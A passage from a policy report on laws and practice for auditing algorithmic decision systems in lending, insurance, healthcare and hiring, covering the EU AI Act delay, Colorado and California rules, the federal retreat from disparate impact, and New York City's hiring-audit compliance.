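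A company could let evaluators working inside it examine the system during development and have independent outsiders choose the final test cases. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that a provider should not be able to define the benchmark, select the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny. They suggest that regulators approve qualified auditors and set minimum standards for their methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes calls for a "safe harbour" to protect researchers who test a model without a company's invitation.

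## What audit laws require and how often audits are done

Few laws require a company to measure how often its decision system wrongly refuses people. Most require documents, a comparison of selection rates between groups, or a human decision on each denial. Legislators have delayed or replaced several of these laws. The table shows their status as of December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires | When | Who sees the result | Status |
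|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, developers | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Before release | Authorities that ask for the records | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, lenders and insurers | Assessment of effects on people's rights | Before first use | National authority | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Colorado insurance regulation | Governance and testing of models that use outside consumer data | During use | State insurance division | In force |
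| Colorado AI law | Notices, explanations and human review | Around each decision | The person affected | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| California law on AI in health insurance | A clinician's decision on each medical denial, and periodic reviews of the tool | During use | State regulators | In force |
| California AB 801 | State examination of mortgage lenders | At least every four years | The lender, law enforcement and regulators | Enacted September 30, 2026 |
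| New York City Local Law 144 | Comparison of selection rates by sex and race | Within the year before use | The public, in summary | In force |

### Credit and insurance under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Developers must check their data for bias, keep logs, make human oversight possible and test the system before release. The Act requires test thresholds suited to the system's purpose but gives no numbers, so a developer could choose lenient ones. Developers of these systems also certify their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

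A lender or insurer that uses such a system must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment identifies the people the system could harm, the likely harms, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints. It does not have to include a measured wrongful-denial rate.

The insurance category concerns the sale and pricing of policies rather than payment for a particular treatment, so it may also leave out prior authorization. A separate category covers public authorities that decide who can receive essential services, including healthcare. A private European insurer using a tool like nH Predict could plausibly argue that neither category applies.

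These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the start to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use on that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore install a model in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it made no significant changes to the design.

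### Colorado's insurance rules and AI law

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in ways that discriminate unfairly. The regulation in force requires insurers to document how they govern and test these models and to report to the state. It first applied to life insurers, and the state extended it to health and private car insurers in October 2025.

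A draft Colorado rule for life insurers, published in 2023, proposed a much more specific test. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums after allowing for factors such as age. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, they would have to look for the variables responsible. This test can be stricter than the four-fifths rule. In the earlier student-loan example, approval rates of 68% and 75.5% passed the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 90%, but the 7.5-point gap exceeds the draft's five-point threshold.

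Colorado's broader AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to assess their systems for discrimination every year in areas such as lending, hiring and insurance. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and in May they replaced it with a narrower law. The new law drops the yearly assessments and instead requires companies to tell people when an automated system contributed to a decision, explain refusals, and let people correct their data or ask for human review.

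These rights help people who suspect a mistake and have time to pursue it. They are much less useful for finding a gap between groups, because a refused applicant sees only their own decision.

### State limits on AI denials of care

Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own circumstances and cannot rely only on data about a group. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually.

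None of these three laws sets a maximum wrongful-denial rate or requires a trial before release. California requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically but doesn't specify how to measure it.

A human decision is also only a partial safeguard. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that software can influence reviewers by choosing and summarising the evidence they see. They propose that insurers use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that clinicians review complex ones without an AI summary or recommendation. This would save insurers less time, but a reviewer who reads the original file is more likely to notice a scan that the software missed.

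Many patients fall outside the state laws. State insurance law generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Federal regulations set some standards for AI in Medicare Advantage, but Mello and colleagues note that insurers don't have to maintain a process to ensure compliance.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

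The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, effective July 21, 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress that spring that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

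#### The legal argument

The bureau bases its case mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the credit law has no such language and simply forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. When the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into the regulation in 1977, it relied on congressional reports rather than the statute itself.

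Those reports are also the opponents' best evidence. The Senate's 1976 report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Opponents add that the statute's wording supports such claims and that agencies read it that way for almost 50 years. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the dispute will probably reach the Court, and the conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

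#### The policy argument

Supporters also say that the old rule encouraged lenders to consider race. A lender worried about liability might adjust its policies to produce acceptable numbers, or avoid a cheaper or more innovative method because it was unsure how the method would affect each group. The trade group America's Credit Unions supported the change partly because it expects that reducing uncertainty will help new and inclusive credit programmes.

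In principle, lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people, as one industry commenter told the bureau. But they rarely see the profit they lost by refusing good borrowers, because they observe repayment only on the loans they make, a problem known as selective labels.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces credit law against businesses such as car dealers, went further on August 7, when both of its commissioners voted to stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that almost every policy affects groups differently, so disparate-impact theory gives agencies nearly unlimited discretion over whom to pursue. It also says the only reliable defence is to balance results by race, which may itself violate the Constitution.

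The commission also criticises the statistics because examiners estimate race from surnames and addresses, which produces high error rates for minorities. The warning is fair, but these errors can make a gap in approval rates look smaller as well as larger. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White ones. If 30% of the people classified as Black are White, and 5% of those classified as White are Black, the measured rates will be 66% and 79%, provided the errors are unrelated to approval. The apparent gap shrinks from 20 points to 13. The method could instead exaggerate the gap if the Black applicants it identifies live mainly in poor neighbourhoods and the lender refuses such applicants more often. Mortgage lenders ask applicants about their race, so they can measure the method's errors on their own files.

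Both agencies will still pursue intentional discrimination, including cases where a neutral rule is a pretext for it. Such enforcement would do little about a variable like the school default rate in the Earnest case, because a lender could include it purely to predict defaults. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), a civil rights group, objects that lenders can now use models that unnecessarily exclude creditworthy people without having to adopt a fairer alternative.

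The disagreement is mainly about the search for such alternatives. A lender that trains 60 models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap uses race to choose a model, though not to judge any individual applicant. Critics of disparate impact see this as a step towards racial balancing, while supporters see it as removing a barrier that served no business purpose. The change could discourage even voluntary audits, since some commenters asked the bureau to clarify whether lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance.

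#### The lawsuits

The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance used four language models to classify the comments and found that 96% of the unique ones opposed removing disparate impact. The bureau replied that policy objections cannot override the law.

The Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on May 27. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, provide fair-lending testing, so they also have a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the new rule while the case proceeds, and the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers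 filed a second suit on October 29. The new rule remains in force while both cases continue.

The FTC has also begun to undo past enforcement. It said it had agreed to modify compliance obligations for two car-dealer groups and a person formerly associated with a third. The housing department has moved in the same direction, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). Borrowers may therefore have to bring disparate-impact claims over home loans without federal help.

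#### California's response

States can still enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with Earnest. California has added a law, described in CalMatters' *AB 801* (2026), that requires a state regulator to regularly examine whether the banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders it oversees comply with laws against discrimination in mortgage lending. In a statement published by the Greenlining Institute, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, the bill's author, described it as filling the gap left by the federal government.

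In June, the bill covered compliance with nondiscrimination laws generally, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026). The enacted version covers only mortgages, so it doesn't require these examinations for car loans, where the loss of the federal effects test matters most.

If a state examines lenders every four years, a lender that installs a new model the month after an examination could use it for nearly four years before the state examines it. At 10,000 applications a year, that is almost 40,000 decisions. The findings stay confidential, so a refused borrower would not learn that the regulator had found a problem.

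### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence on compliance because employers must publish their audit results. An employer cannot use software that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, then divides each rate by the highest one, as is done under the four-fifths rule. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

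The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 40% can publish it and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The city's method can also hide a gap between groups when a tool produces scores. The auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only those near the top. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 85%. But 6% of the first group and 4% of the second score in the top 5% of all candidates, a ratio of about two thirds.

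The ratio also doesn't account for who applies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that an employer who hires 50 of 100 men and one of two women gets a perfect score. They also imagine a company with such a poor reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. If the company accepts men and women at equal rates, a model trained on its choices may learn to require stronger qualifications from women, and the ratio will not reveal this. An auditor could detect it by comparing the qualifications of the accepted men and women.

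#### How many employers comply

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Only 18 of the 391 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit. The compliance rate is unknown because employers decide for themselves whether their software assists decisions enough to fall under the law, and outsiders can't see which software they use. The rate would be 4.6% if all 391 used covered tools, but 45% if only 40 did. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because a missing report may mean either that an employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply.

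The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that New York City's consumer protection department was missing possible violations of the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The department relied mostly on complaints and received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. That count is little evidence of how well the tools worked, because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them, let alone that the employer should have published an audit. The city could learn more by requiring a sample of employers to list all their hiring software, including tools they believe the law does not cover.

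The published audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are, because an employer with a poor ratio has more reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, or to stop using it before the audit is due. Only stopping use protects candidates, and the public record does not show which of the two an employer did. A published ratio may also describe other employers' candidates, because the rules sometimes allow several users of a tool to rely on an audit of their combined data.

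### What insurers and hospitals report

In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that 84% of them used AI for some operational purpose.

| Use of AI | Share of insurers |
|---|---|
| Any operational purpose | 84% |
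| Managing the use of care, broadly defined | 56% |
| Deciding claims | 44% |
| Prior authorization | 37% |

Mello and colleagues write, without giving percentages, that a significant share of insurers did not document their models' accuracy or test the models for bias. Fewer than a quarter of insurers told doctors and hospitals when they had used AI. About half had a process for deciding when to tell patients.

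These figures are shares of companies, not decisions, so an insurer that uses AI to approve one type of scan counts the same as one that uses it on every request. The companies also reported the answers themselves, in a survey run by their regulators, and one could answer "yes" to bias testing after a full comparison of denials or only a brief look at a vendor's brochure. A regulator could ask each insurer for its latest test report, the number of cases tested and one change it made as a result.

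Thorough auditing is harder when an insurer uses many tools. Mello and colleagues report that one large insurer had about 1,000, and they consider meaningful oversight unrealistic at that scale. Auditing each one as thoroughly as the prior-authorization system in the earlier plan, at $200,000 per tool, would cost $200 million. But many of those tools probably don't influence denials. Mello and colleagues recommend scrutinizing most closely the tools that could wrongly indicate that a request does not qualify, which would make the task much more manageable.

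*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated one for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to run these checks.

A hospital that buys a model may have fewer staff able to test it, but the model needs testing just as much, as Michigan's results with Epic's original sepsis model show. The survey cannot show how good the hospitals' evaluations were or whether a poor result led anyone to change or withdraw a model.

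Even this kind of count is hard to find for lenders. Black and colleagues describe how fair-lending teams test models, but their 35 interviews cannot show how many lenders do so.

### Whether required audits reduce harm

No published study appears to show that legally requiring audits of decision systems has reduced wrongful denials or discrimination. New York's law is the most obvious one to study, but few employers have published audits, and nobody measured their selection rates before the law took effect. In health insurance, Stanford Health Policy notes that no public data show whether AI has made outcomes better or worse, and Medicare's WISeR programme is unlikely to isolate AI's effect.

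The closest encouraging evidence comes from an audit that no law required. Researchers tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph and published each company's results. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies named in that audit and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points within months. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 23% and 31% for the same group.

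The comparison suggests that public criticism led the three companies to fix their products, though the comparison group had only two companies. Insurers and lenders may respond more slowly, because outsiders can check software's answer about a labelled photograph much more easily than they can check a denied claim or loan.

California could run a much better test with its new examinations. If the state covered 200 lenders and examined 50 a year in random order, then after two years researchers could compare denial rates and racial gaps at the 100 lenders already examined with those at the 100 not yet examined. Public mortgage records already include applicants' race and lenders' decisions, so the state would only need to publish the examination dates.
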